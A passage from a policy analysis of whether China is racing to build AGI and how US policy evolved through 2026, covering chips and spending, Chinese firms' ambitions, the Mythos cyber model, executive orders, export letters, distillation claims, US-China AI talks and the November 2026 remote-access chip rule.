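The Chinese state funds AGI research. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence opened in 2020 with support from the city and two national ministries. Its director, Song-Chun Zhu, is a computer vision expert who previously worked at the University of California, Los Angeles. He doubts that making language models larger will lead to AGI, and thinks a truly general system must be able to act in the physical world.

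*Wuhan’s AI Development*, a CSET study by Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025), found that China's leading state-funded institutes were exploring such alternatives, including AI that learns through a body or a real environment. Local governments have their own programmes. Jamestown cites measures that Beijing's city government adopted in 2023 to pool computing power from several cloud services and look for new paths to AGI. It also cites schemes in Anhui and Shanghai.

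China's research on several possible routes to AGI makes its largest language models an inadequate basis, on their own, for judging its intentions. If one of the alternatives worked, counting Nvidia chips would have been a poor way to predict it. But this research does not in itself amount to a programme to reach AGI first, and much of it would be useful for robots even if it never led to AGI.

The known projects are also small or aimed at ordinary uses. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from early 2025 between a sceptic and someone who believes China is racing to AGI, describes an industry ministry funding round that listed AGI alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots. The round's AGI projects aimed to build data centres with 1,024 GPUs, half as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. Local programmes emphasised health care, city management and self-driving cars.

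### Chips and money

A state trying to reach AGI first by the American method would concentrate its best chips in a few places. ChinaTalk's believer argues that China would build clusters of 100,000 chips, as American companies have, if export controls did not keep it short of advanced ones. The sceptic cites an estimate that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters. Those chips were spread across smaller data centres, many of them underused.

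Beijing has since had a chance to get better chips, but in November 2026 it was still keeping about 600,000 Nvidia H200s waiting in Hong Kong. In February, Chan had named China's slow approval of these chips as one of three signs that it was not sprinting to AGI. The other two were that Beijing had not taken over the data centres of companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, and that it was still encouraging companies to publish their models. The government plans a national computing network, but its data chief describes it as a long-term effort to make better use of scattered facilities.

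The chips in Hong Kong are strong evidence that China is not rushing to build AGI. They are weaker evidence that it has no ambition to build it, because a government that expected AGI in fifteen years might well protect its own chip industry first.

Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put US private AI investment in 2025 at about 23 times China's. The figure leaves out government funds, state bank loans and what large companies spend from their own revenue. DeepSeek, which had no outside investors in early 2025, would have added nothing to such a count at the time.

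The table gives some of the spending that a count of private investment misses, using ChinaTalk's and Chan's figures.

| Spending | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, cloud and AI hardware, three years from 2025 | 380 billion yuan | $17.5 billion |
| Bank of China, support for the AI industry, five years from 2025 | 1 trillion yuan | $28 billion |
| Microsoft, capital spending on AI, 2025 | $80 billion | $80 billion |
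| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, plans for 2026 as of April | $650 billion | $650 billion |

The Bank of China's money includes loans and covers robotics, new materials and biomanufacturing. Even if all of it went to AI models, it would not come close to closing the gap, because the private figure also omits American companies' own spending. The ratio of 23 therefore makes China's AI spending look smaller than it is, but the United States still spends more.

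A spending gap is also weak evidence about intentions. Chinese companies have less capital and cannot freely buy the best chips, so they would spend less even if they wanted AGI as much as their American competitors do.

### What Chinese companies want

Several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that "our destination is AGI". By 2025, according to ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, DeepSeek was betting on three routes: mathematics and coding, natural language, and models that also handle images and other kinds of input. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, has talked about researching superintelligence and aiming to lead the world. The founders of Moonshot and MiniMax have similar ambitions.

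Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, went furthest in a speech in the autumn of 2025, which Chan quotes. He said that the industry now regarded AGI as a certainty, and that AI would then develop into a superintelligence "capable of iterative self-improvement". This prediction is close to the American argument that AI will speed up AI research.

Wu's reasons appear commercial. Earlier that year he had said that AGI would create the world's largest industry, because wages make up half of the world's economic output. Alibaba sells the computing power such an industry would need.

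Not everyone in China shares this enthusiasm. Robin Li, who runs Baidu, has said that nobody yet knows how to reach AGI, and the start-up 01.AI has pulled back from building its own foundation models. The term is also good marketing. Qian, in *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that makes fun of the hype, and advises anyone asking whether China takes AGI seriously to define AGI and specify who in China they mean.

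Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai, found that Chinese laboratories define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and regard it as one long-term goal among several. Asia Society contrasts this with American talk of a godlike machine, but the definition is very close to the one in OpenAI's charter.

The companies are also becoming harder to separate from the state. Asia Society reports that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and that its valuation depends on expected government support. Zhipu sells mainly to state customers. Officials could direct such companies more easily than wholly independent ones, though these ties do not make the companies' goals the government's.

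### Do China's leaders believe in a winner?

There is little sign that China is racing to AGI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the independent researcher Kristy Loke write in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (The Wire China, 2025) that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent and see today's methods as a promising step that will probably not be enough to reach it. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. No country "won" any of those technologies, though some used them much better than others.

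Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Transformer that the Chinese Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals "five years from now". He sees AI Plus as a continuation of that practical approach.

Many Chinese technologists also think that being second is tolerable. At a conference on AGI at Tsinghua University in January 2026, Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that once someone has shown that a technical path works, Chinese teams can quickly copy it and sometimes do better, as they did with electric cars. A government that agreed would have no reason to panic about an American lead, but it would be wrong if AGI let the leader stop everyone else from catching up.

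The best quotation for the other side comes from Gao Wen, the head of a state laboratory, who once briefed Xi on AI. In February 2025 he wrote in the *People's Daily* that the world was moving from weak to strong AI, and called AI a "strategic commanding height in great power competition". This is the language of rivalry, but many American officials talked about semiconductors in similar terms without expecting one country to dominate for good.

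ChinaTalk judged that the sceptic made the stronger case in its debate, above all on government policy. It found no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI within years, but warned that this could change.

Public documents can leave out a government's concerns about AGI. The US government's October 2022 rule did not mention AGI either, yet Tarun Chhabra later said that language models and where they might lead had been a major concern. If that is true, a Chinese analyst who relied on the published rule would have missed it. The Politburo reveals even less about its private discussions than the White House does.

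Chan doubts that Beijing is hiding an AGI programme, because state institutes and local governments use the term openly and company founders talk about it all the time. This shows that the subject is not taboo, but it does not rule out a secret project, since public research could provide cover for one. The untouched H200s are better evidence against a secret project, because one that followed the American approach would need chips like those.

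### "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

Ó hÉigeartaigh's paper "The Most Dangerous Fiction" makes the broadest case against the idea of a US-China race. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of China racing to superintelligence and permanent dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In The Wire China, he and Loke argue that the race to AGI is among American companies, which use the threat of a Chinese AGI to justify it.

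In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he calls it plausible that AI could at some point let the leading developer keep its advantage indefinitely. But he disputes the claim that China is already competing for that advantage.

The history supports much of this. Altman was warning of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" in 2017, and the congressional commission that proposed an American one in 2024 produced no evidence of a Chinese counterpart. Some of the later support is not fully independent, because Transformer's article draws on another paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, but Chan and ChinaTalk reached similar conclusions about the Chinese government. "Almost entirely" is the weakest part of the claim, because Wu and Gao have each put forward part of the story on their own. Wu talks about superintelligence and Gao about a contest between great powers, though in the remarks quoted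 here neither says that the first country to build superintelligence will rule the rest.

One reply is that Washington has reason to worry even if only Chinese companies are racing. If Alibaba built a system that could automate AI research, Beijing could take control of it even if the government had never planned to build one. The US government has no programme to build AGI either, yet its officials assume that the country would benefit if OpenAI or Anthropic built it first.

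This is a good answer to the argument that Beijing's policy documents settle the matter. It is less persuasive as evidence of an emergency, because a company without the state's help has to compete for chips and money like any other. Chinese companies have also been publishing many of their best models. If DeepSeek published an AGI model, the dangers would be serious, but China would not have a monopoly.

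A contributor to *China won’t win the AI race but would it be much worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, observes that people who expect AI to bring only gradual economic and military advantages, rather than permanent dominance, may see even more reason to race. The contributor considers such a race deeply regrettable and wants governments to coordinate to end it.

Another reply is that China's intentions can change faster than its supply of chips. The Politburo could quickly make AGI a national priority, but China would need years to build the chip factories to support that decision. If the United States sold chips freely until it had proof of a Chinese race, the chips would already be in China when the proof arrived. Aschenbrenner gave this kind of warning in 2024 when he wrote about Beijing waking up to AGI.

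That is a sensible reason to consider what China could do as well as what it wants to do. But the argument supports controls whatever Beijing plans, so anyone who relies on it should stop claiming that China is already racing. It also leaves out the possibility that American policy will affect what Beijing decides.

### Could Washington create the race it fears?

Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if the American story of a race takes hold. Export controls might convince Chinese leaders that AI matters more than they had thought, and talk of dominance might persuade them that losing would be intolerable. Lawfare adds that a country that races ahead often speeds up its competitors, because AI knowledge leaks.

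The evidence is strongest for chips. Chan told Congress that the first Trump administration's restrictions and then Biden's controls shocked the Chinese government and made self-sufficiency a much higher priority. Washington gave Chinese companies an urgent reason to join an effort that already existed, since China had been trying to build a chip industry for decades and had set out in 2014 to lead the world by 2030. This drive for chips would make it easier to start a race to AGI, but it is not itself such a race.

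There is much less evidence that American talk has changed Chinese thinking about AGI. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan. The plan's opening sentence says that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Sacks told the publication Transformer that a Chinese participant at one meeting said this sentence made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

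That remark comes from one unnamed person, but it describes a plausible way for a race to begin, in which officials who want to go slowly lose arguments to colleagues who can cite what the Americans are saying. According to the Wire China article, cooperation is also harder because Washington put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on the Entity List and because the international network of government AI safety institutes left out Chinese institutions.

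The forum discussion *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower* quotes a podcast speaker's account of a visit to Beijing, which suggests a calmer reaction. He said the investors and technologists he met, whom he did not name, had a "quiet confidence" that American measures would not stop China. He also reported national plans to build data centres and make the necessary chips. Their confidence does not necessarily mean that they are in a hurry to catch up.

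If American talk about AGI had set off a Chinese race, China's policy documents should have changed after late 2024, when the proposal for an AGI Manhattan Project made that talk hard to miss. AI Plus, published in August 2025, did not mention AGI. Officials had probably drafted most of it before the White House published its plan a month earlier, so the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 is a better test. It contains one cautious phrase about exploring paths to general AI and reserves extraordinary measures for the technologies that Washington was withholding.

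## April to October 2026: stronger models revive the fear of losing

For most of its first fifteen months, the second Trump administration treated warnings about powerful AI as an excuse for regulation. Sacks spoke of a "doomer industrial complex", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, and he and Sriram Krishnan had dismissed the idea that AGI was close. On 20 March 2026 the White House proposed a legal framework that, according to GZERO Media, would largely leave American companies alone so they could outpace Chinese rivals. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

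### Why Mythos worried officials who doubted AGI

A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that a program's makers don't yet know about and so have had no time to fix. Anthropic said that Mythos could find and exploit such flaws in every major operating system and web browser if a user told it to. The model could also combine several flaws in one attack, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. Anthropic kept the model from the public and gave it to roughly 50 companies and organisations through Project Glasswing so they could repair their software first.

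The government could check these claims itself. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, was soon using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products, according to Platformer, whose columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos by early May, so the problem was no longer confined to one company.

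Some of the first alarm came from the Treasury. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with the heads of large financial companies. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, also met Dario Amodei. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that one concern was that hackers could use such tools to break into the financial system. The White House was asking Anthropic for help while also trying to punish it. The Pentagon had recently labelled the company a "supply chain risk" for refusing to let the military use its models in lethal autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

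An official could worry about Mythos without believing any forecast about AGI, because the model could already break into software, and banks and power companies were obvious targets. Mythos also gave the United States a practical reason to stay ahead of China. If American companies build such a model first, defenders can use it to fix their software before a rival has something similar, and a longer lead gives them more time. This reason holds even if being first does not bring lasting dominance.

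### Was it a "sea change"?

Chris McGuire, who had worked on the 2022 chip controls, said in a podcast interview that Mythos caused "a sea change in Washington on AI policy" (Schneider 2026, *Emergency Pod*). He thought the administration had accepted that powerful models need regulation but was acting reactively and chaotically. McGuire had long wanted stricter controls, so he had reason to see the change as a vindication.

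The administration's hesitation in May makes the change look smaller. Early that month, officials were considering a formal government review of new models before release. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested licensing them much as the government approves new medicines. Trump was due to sign a milder order on 21 May but called off the signing hours before the ceremony. Fortune (2026) quotes him saying that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead".

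Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) also reports a more ordinary explanation, that several chief executives could not attend. Administration officials were also quarreling with each other. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bessent thought Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was moving too slowly.

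CSIS concluded from the order that Trump finally signed on 2 June that Mythos had done "very little to change the overall approach". Ten days later, the Commerce Department took much more drastic action against Anthropic, which CSIS's assessment of the order did not cover. McGuire spoke after that action, and his description fits what officials were willing to do in an emergency better than it fits the rules they wrote.

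### What the June order requires

Executive Order 14409, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several departments 60 days to set up a voluntary system:

1. Officials develop classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
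3. A developer can let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer together choose partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive the model early.

A leaked draft had allowed 90 days for the third step. The final text also says this part of the order does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models. CSIS doubted that the system would change much, because the main American developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models. The order also told agencies to strengthen federal networks and had the Treasury set up a clearinghouse for companies and the government to coordinate repairs of software flaws.

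The officials would test models' cyber ability, which shows what they were worried about. The order doesn't mention AGI or require a test of whether a model could automate AI research, which an administration preparing for a rival to pull away through self-improving AI would also have wanted to know. The order doesn't name China either. It commits the government to strengthening American "global AI dominance" and protecting American inventions from theft by "adversaries", but China had more influence on the decision to delay the order than on its wording.

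### What the national security memorandum requires

Three days later Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced Biden's memorandum of October 2024. It is mainly about getting the armed forces and intelligence agencies to use AI faster. It gave them 120 days to revise their purchasing rules so they could bring in the newest models from several suppliers. Companies must not be able to disable or secretly alter a system that the armed forces depend on, and agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. These rules are clearly a response to the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

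Other provisions relate more directly to competition with China. Agencies must help willing companies protect their models, including against "malicious distillation attacks", and intelligence agencies must prioritize studying foreign AI. They must also plan for enough secure computing power of their own. The memorandum refers to "competitors" that use AI for military purposes with little regard for human oversight but, like the executive order, never names China.

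Trump also promised in the memorandum to secure a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over every adversary. The phrase resembles Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", but it is weak evidence of a belief in a race to AGI. The memorandum describes how the government will buy, test and use AI, and does not mention AGI or say that being first would decide the contest. Presidents have also often promised the armed forces a lasting advantage in other technologies.

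In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who had worked on Biden's worldwide chip plan, saw more continuity than change in the memorandum. His co-author Vinh Nguyen, a former AI chief at the NSA, thought the government was trying to manage its dependence on technology that it had not built and could not replace. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, instead reads the two June documents together as a more cautious approach. The memorandum does demand testing and human accountability, but as conditions for moving faster.

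### The government cuts off Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June. By Friday night nobody could use it.

Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, had apparently phoned the administration about a jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get round a model's safeguards. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon raised its concerns with Bessent. At 5.21 on Friday afternoon the Bureau of Industry and Security sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a company that a particular export now needs a licence. The letter covered access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 by any foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

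Under US export law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California counts as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic could not check the nationality of every user, and some of its own employees were foreigners, so it disabled both models for everyone (Kahn, 2026).

Anthropic said that a demonstration of the jailbreak had revealed only minor weaknesses, which other public models shared, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but the government did not publish its evidence. On 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew the licence requirement. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to stronger cyber safeguards and closer cooperation with the government. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*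 (2026) adds that OpenAI was asked to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

Fear of losing to China does not explain the letter well. The letter shut out Canadian and Japanese users as well as Chinese ones, and in practice it shut out Americans too. Jacob Helberg, who had campaigned for a race to AGI before joining the State Department, later said that the curbs were meant to keep infrastructure safe, according to The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026). A rule aimed at foreigners is an odd remedy for a jailbreak, since an American criminal could use the jailbreak just as easily. But Trump had ruled out compulsory licences for new models ten days before the letter, and the Commerce Department already had powers under export law.

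McGuire also pointed out that the administration was refusing to enforce the Biden-era control on model weights, yet had now imposed a harsher one on a single company. On Sunday 31 May, BIS had issued emergency guidance to stop the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies buying the best American chips without a licence. That gap had opened because the administration was not enforcing the Framework. Canadians lost access to the two American models for more than two weeks while, in McGuire's view, other loopholes still let China get chips to build its own models.

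Chips were also the more delicate subject. Jordan Schneider, the podcast's host, said officials were anxious not to upset the October 2025 truce with Beijing, because China could cut off rare earths again. Restricting one American company's model carried much less risk of upsetting the truce.

### Distillation and access to American models

Controlling chips does little good if China can get the results of American computing power another way. One way is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Developers routinely distill their own models. When a developer distills a competitor's model without permission, it gains some of the abilities that the competitor developed using chips the copier could not buy.

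The US government has accused half a dozen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI (Zhipu) and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Beijing called the accusations groundless. Both statements come from a summary of Bloomberg's reporting by the Russian news agency Prime. The summary gives no data to support either.

Such charges are hard for outsiders to judge. An American company can see which accounts sent it a suspicious number of questions, but not what the customers did with the answers. A Chinese company knows what it trained on but has strong reasons not to disclose it. OpenAI had said in January 2025 that it had evidence against DeepSeek, but it too had a commercial reason to make the claim. The most useful evidence would connect particular accounts to a particular company and show that its model had traits it was unlikely to have learned elsewhere.

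McGuire raised a broader concern, that Chinese laboratories use American models to speed up their research, as American laboratories do. He wanted to restrict Chinese companies' access to these models wherever the companies operate. His proposal applies the second step of the AGI argument, that AI will speed up AI research, to export policy. Such restrictions are much harder to enforce than a ban on a machine that weighs many tonnes, because a customer can reach a model through an account in another country.

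### Washington's reaction to Kimi K3

In mid-July Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Alibaba released a new model within days. The releases surprised many people in Washington. In *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, Chow (2026) wrote that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks for the first time. Alibaba owns his newspaper, the *South China Morning Post*.

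A month earlier, McGuire had estimated that the open models were about a year behind, and he expected one to reach Mythos's level around eight months later. The two estimates may not measure the same thing, since a model can match a rival on common tests and still be far worse at finding flaws in software. But a lead of weeks would leave defenders very little time to fix those flaws.

Chow describes three questions that Washington then had to answer:

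- how tightly to control access to the best American models
- whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, inside the United States
- how to get other countries to adopt American AI.

Strict control over American models protects them from copying, but it also gives foreign customers a reason to choose a Chinese model that nobody can switch off. DeepSeek made this point after the Fable episode, saying that advanced AI should not belong only to a few or be open to withdrawal at any time. In July, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

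McGuire doubted that China's openness would last. He did not see how Washington could allow anyone to publish a model like Mythos if it applied the reasoning of the Fable letter consistently. He and Schneider both expected Beijing to become more restrictive once Chinese models were that dangerous. Ryan Fedasiuk, who had co-written CSET's 2020 paper on alliances, told Chow that he didn't think "anybody truly knows what's going on".

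### The argument over slowing down

On 12 September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay that proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the first. Sam Altman said he agreed and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment. Elon Musk also endorsed the essay. More than 1,100 people who work on AI also asked for a deliberate pace. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

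Opponents answered that China would catch up. In the simplest version of their argument, a three-month US pause while China carried on would cut an eight-month American lead to five months, but would turn a six-week American lead into a six-week Chinese one.

But that assumes Chinese companies advance at the same speed whatever American companies do. If they keep up mainly by copying, they can close the gap during a pause but will then have nothing left to copy. People who accuse China of industrial-scale distillation therefore have less reason to fear that it would pull ahead, though they still have reason to fear that the US would lose its lead.

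Some supporters of slowing down replied that a firm lead in compute makes a slowdown possible. A company that pauses training a model keeps its chips and can use them for safety research. When it resumes, it can train faster than a competitor with a tenth as many chips. On this view, strict chip controls support a careful pace.

McGuire had made a similar argument in June, though about regulation. He thought that stopping development would not work because other countries would eventually reach the same level. A government needs a large lead, he said, because good rules take time to write and some will go wrong. Biden's officials had spent a year discussing just one rule, the AI Diffusion Framework. With China close behind, he said, officials would write rules in a panic, like homework done the night before.

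This reply is persuasive only if a lead in chips produces a lead in models, and Kimi K3 led many in Washington to doubt that. A country with a lead also has no obligation to use it to be more cautious. In May, Trump had cited the US lead as a reason to put off even a voluntary order. The reply also creates a diplomatic problem, because Washington would be asking Beijing to cooperate on safety while trying to keep it permanently short of chips.

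Both governments rejected the warnings. Trump called Amodei's warning a hoax, according to Prime, and Beijing described the message as fear-mongering. On 26 September Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Three days later Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It covers how companies supervise themselves, so a company could keep every promise without slowing its AI development.

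On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. Its 120-day deadline falls around the start of February 2027. In Clayton's view, "the risk of not being first is high".

No senior official of the period came closer than this to giving the fear of coming second as a reason for policy. But Clayton did not say what the country would be first to achieve. His remit used the administration's new name for AI in general, and he could equally have been thinking of cyberattacks, weapons or machines that surpass people. An intelligence chief would call the risk high whether he feared permanent defeat or expected a rival to break into American networks for a year or two.

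### From the Washington summit to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi had met in Washington in late September, between Amodei's essay and the accord. They agreed to begin a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's statement called the talks the China-US AI dialogue.

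Bessent, who had become the main American voice on the subject, explained the plan on 10 November. According to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026), the two sides expected to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement in command. He said the two sides should have no illusions about their differences. A week later, three days before Trump and Xi met again, the Commerce Department restricted China's access to chips in foreign data centres.

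The new rule did not spoil Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes an hour-long meeting with hand-holding and a brief hug. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

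He said that under the agreement humans should take part in "any military decisions", but also that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions", which could leave it free to act alone in smaller ones. The Chinese state news agency's version, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), was more general. It said Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Neither account mentions a way to check that the other side is complying. Each side also gives up little by making such a promise, since generals already want to keep control of their weapons.

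The dialogue so far includes no commitments on how fast either country develops AI. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but that its bad elements needed careful management. Bessent told CNBC that the military agreement had nothing to do with the competition. He said "dangerous" Chinese models were already being used in cyberattacks, and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

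## November 2026: controls on computing power rented abroad

The chip controls covered sales and shipments, but they did not clearly stop a Chinese company from using American chips in someone else's data center over the internet, a practice known as remote access. BIS had known about this gap since at least 2023, and the Trump administration moved to close it in November 2026.

### How Chinese developers rented American chips

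The arrangement worked roughly as follows:

1. A company from Singapore or Malaysia bought Nvidia chips. It needed no US licence, because BIS did not control ordinary sales to either country.
2. The company put the chips in a data centre in Southeast Asia and rented time on them to a Chinese developer.
3. The developer sent its software and data to the data centre and downloaded the results, such as the weights of a finished model.

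Under the 2023 rule, the developer could not buy the same chips without a licence for its own data centre next door. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* restated this for exporters in May 2026.

Renting was often legal, but BIS says an older rule already required a licence if a Chinese company was the real purchaser of the chips or used more than half of a data centre's computing power. In early November 2026 Nvidia told data-centre operators that at least 51 per cent of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. This matches BIS's threshold. If "business" means capacity, an operator with 20,000 H100s could still have rented almost 10,000 of them to Chinese customers.

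There was a case for allowing these rentals. Renting kept Chinese demand away from Huawei, as selling chips was supposed to, but Washington could still have the service cut off. Jessica Brandt had preferred renting to selling for that reason. An operator also knows how many chips each customer uses and for how long, and the US government could ask for those records.

The weakness of this case is that cutting off a laboratory does not recover the weights of a model it has already trained and downloaded. Records are also useful only if the operator knows who its customer really is, and a Chinese company can rent through an intermediary. Even host governments may have known little about the business. In the week before the new rule, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets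 Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

### Why renting did not count as an export

BIS had long advised cloud companies that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the agency's reasoning that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The customer receives the results of calculations run on a chip that stays in place.

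The Remote Access Security Act was meant to change this by giving BIS explicit power to restrict foreign adversaries' use of controlled technology through cloud services. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, but it has not become law. BIS had campaigned for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed a new law, but in November the administration went ahead with controls without one.

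### What the rule requires

BIS announced the rule on 15 November, filed it for publication the next day and put it into force on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment.

Under the main provision, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to any data centre in the world if the exporter knows that the data centre will give certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP, the US measure of processing performance. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in any of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Data centres run by American companies are not exempt.

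Suppose a data centre in Japan has 5,000 H100s and rents 700 of them to Chinese companies. At about 15,800 TPP each, the rented chips total 11.1 million TPP, and the operator can buy more chips without a licence under this provision. If it rents another 100 to a Chinese customer, the total rises to 12.6 million and its supplier needs a licence to sell it more. Moving the extra 100 to a second site does not avoid this requirement if the two sites are "linked data centres", which share resources and workloads as a single system.

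Several other provisions make the limit harder to avoid:

- **Ownership:** Exporters must find out whether a data centre checks who directly or indirectly owns its customers. If it can't or won't say, BIS presumes that the exporter knows about a forbidden use unless the exporter resolves the doubt.
- **Indirect use:** Renting through an intermediary counts. So does using the chips to train a model for a Chinese company or to supply one to it, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).
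- **Later changes:** A data centre that bought its chips for permitted customers needs a licence before it gives Chinese ones more than the limit.

As an exception, a data centre needs no licence under this provision if its Chinese customers use the computing power only for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that chooses which products or videos to show people, and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. A system that generates new content does not qualify. Chinese shopping and social media companies can therefore keep renting chips for their recommender systems, but the computing power they use for chatbots and coding agents counts towards the limit.

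BIS will judge licence applications case by case. This gives officials much more room to approve them than the presumption of denial BIS set in 2022 for direct sales of the best chips to China.

### How much is 12 million TPP?

The limit of 12 million in total processing performance (TPP) equals about 760 H100s. TechCrunch, quoted by The Vanguard USA, rounded this to 750 H100s or H200s. VOA puts the limit at about 330 of Nvidia's newer chips, which are more than twice as fast.

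| Computing power | Total TPP | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| The new limit | 12 million | 1 |
| Small-order allowance under Biden's Framework, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 2.2 |
| The 2,048 H800s that trained DeepSeek's V3 | 32 million | 2.7 |
| A cluster of 100,000 H100s, like the largest of early 2025 | 1.58 billion | 130 |

With 750 such chips, DeepSeek would have needed about five months to train V3. Training a model with 10^26 operations, the threshold for Biden's control on model weights, would take more than ten years if the chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed.

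Officials who wanted only to stop China from training a frontier model abroad could have set the limit dozens of times higher. A low limit makes it harder to assemble a large cluster from small rentals, but it also restricts companies that only want to run a finished model for their customers. The rule is easier to evade when running a model than when training one, because copies of a finished model can work separately. A Chinese company could, for example, rent 700 chips in each of ten unconnected data centres.

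BIS again cited weapons and security as its reasons. According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), it wanted to stop the listed countries' companies from training advanced models on large numbers of rented chips. It warned that such computing power could speed up work on weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and upset military balances. The concern about military balances could include the fear of a rival with AGI, but does not necessarily do so. BIS called the rule a "logical extension" of existing controls.

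### Five more countries and the end of the Framework

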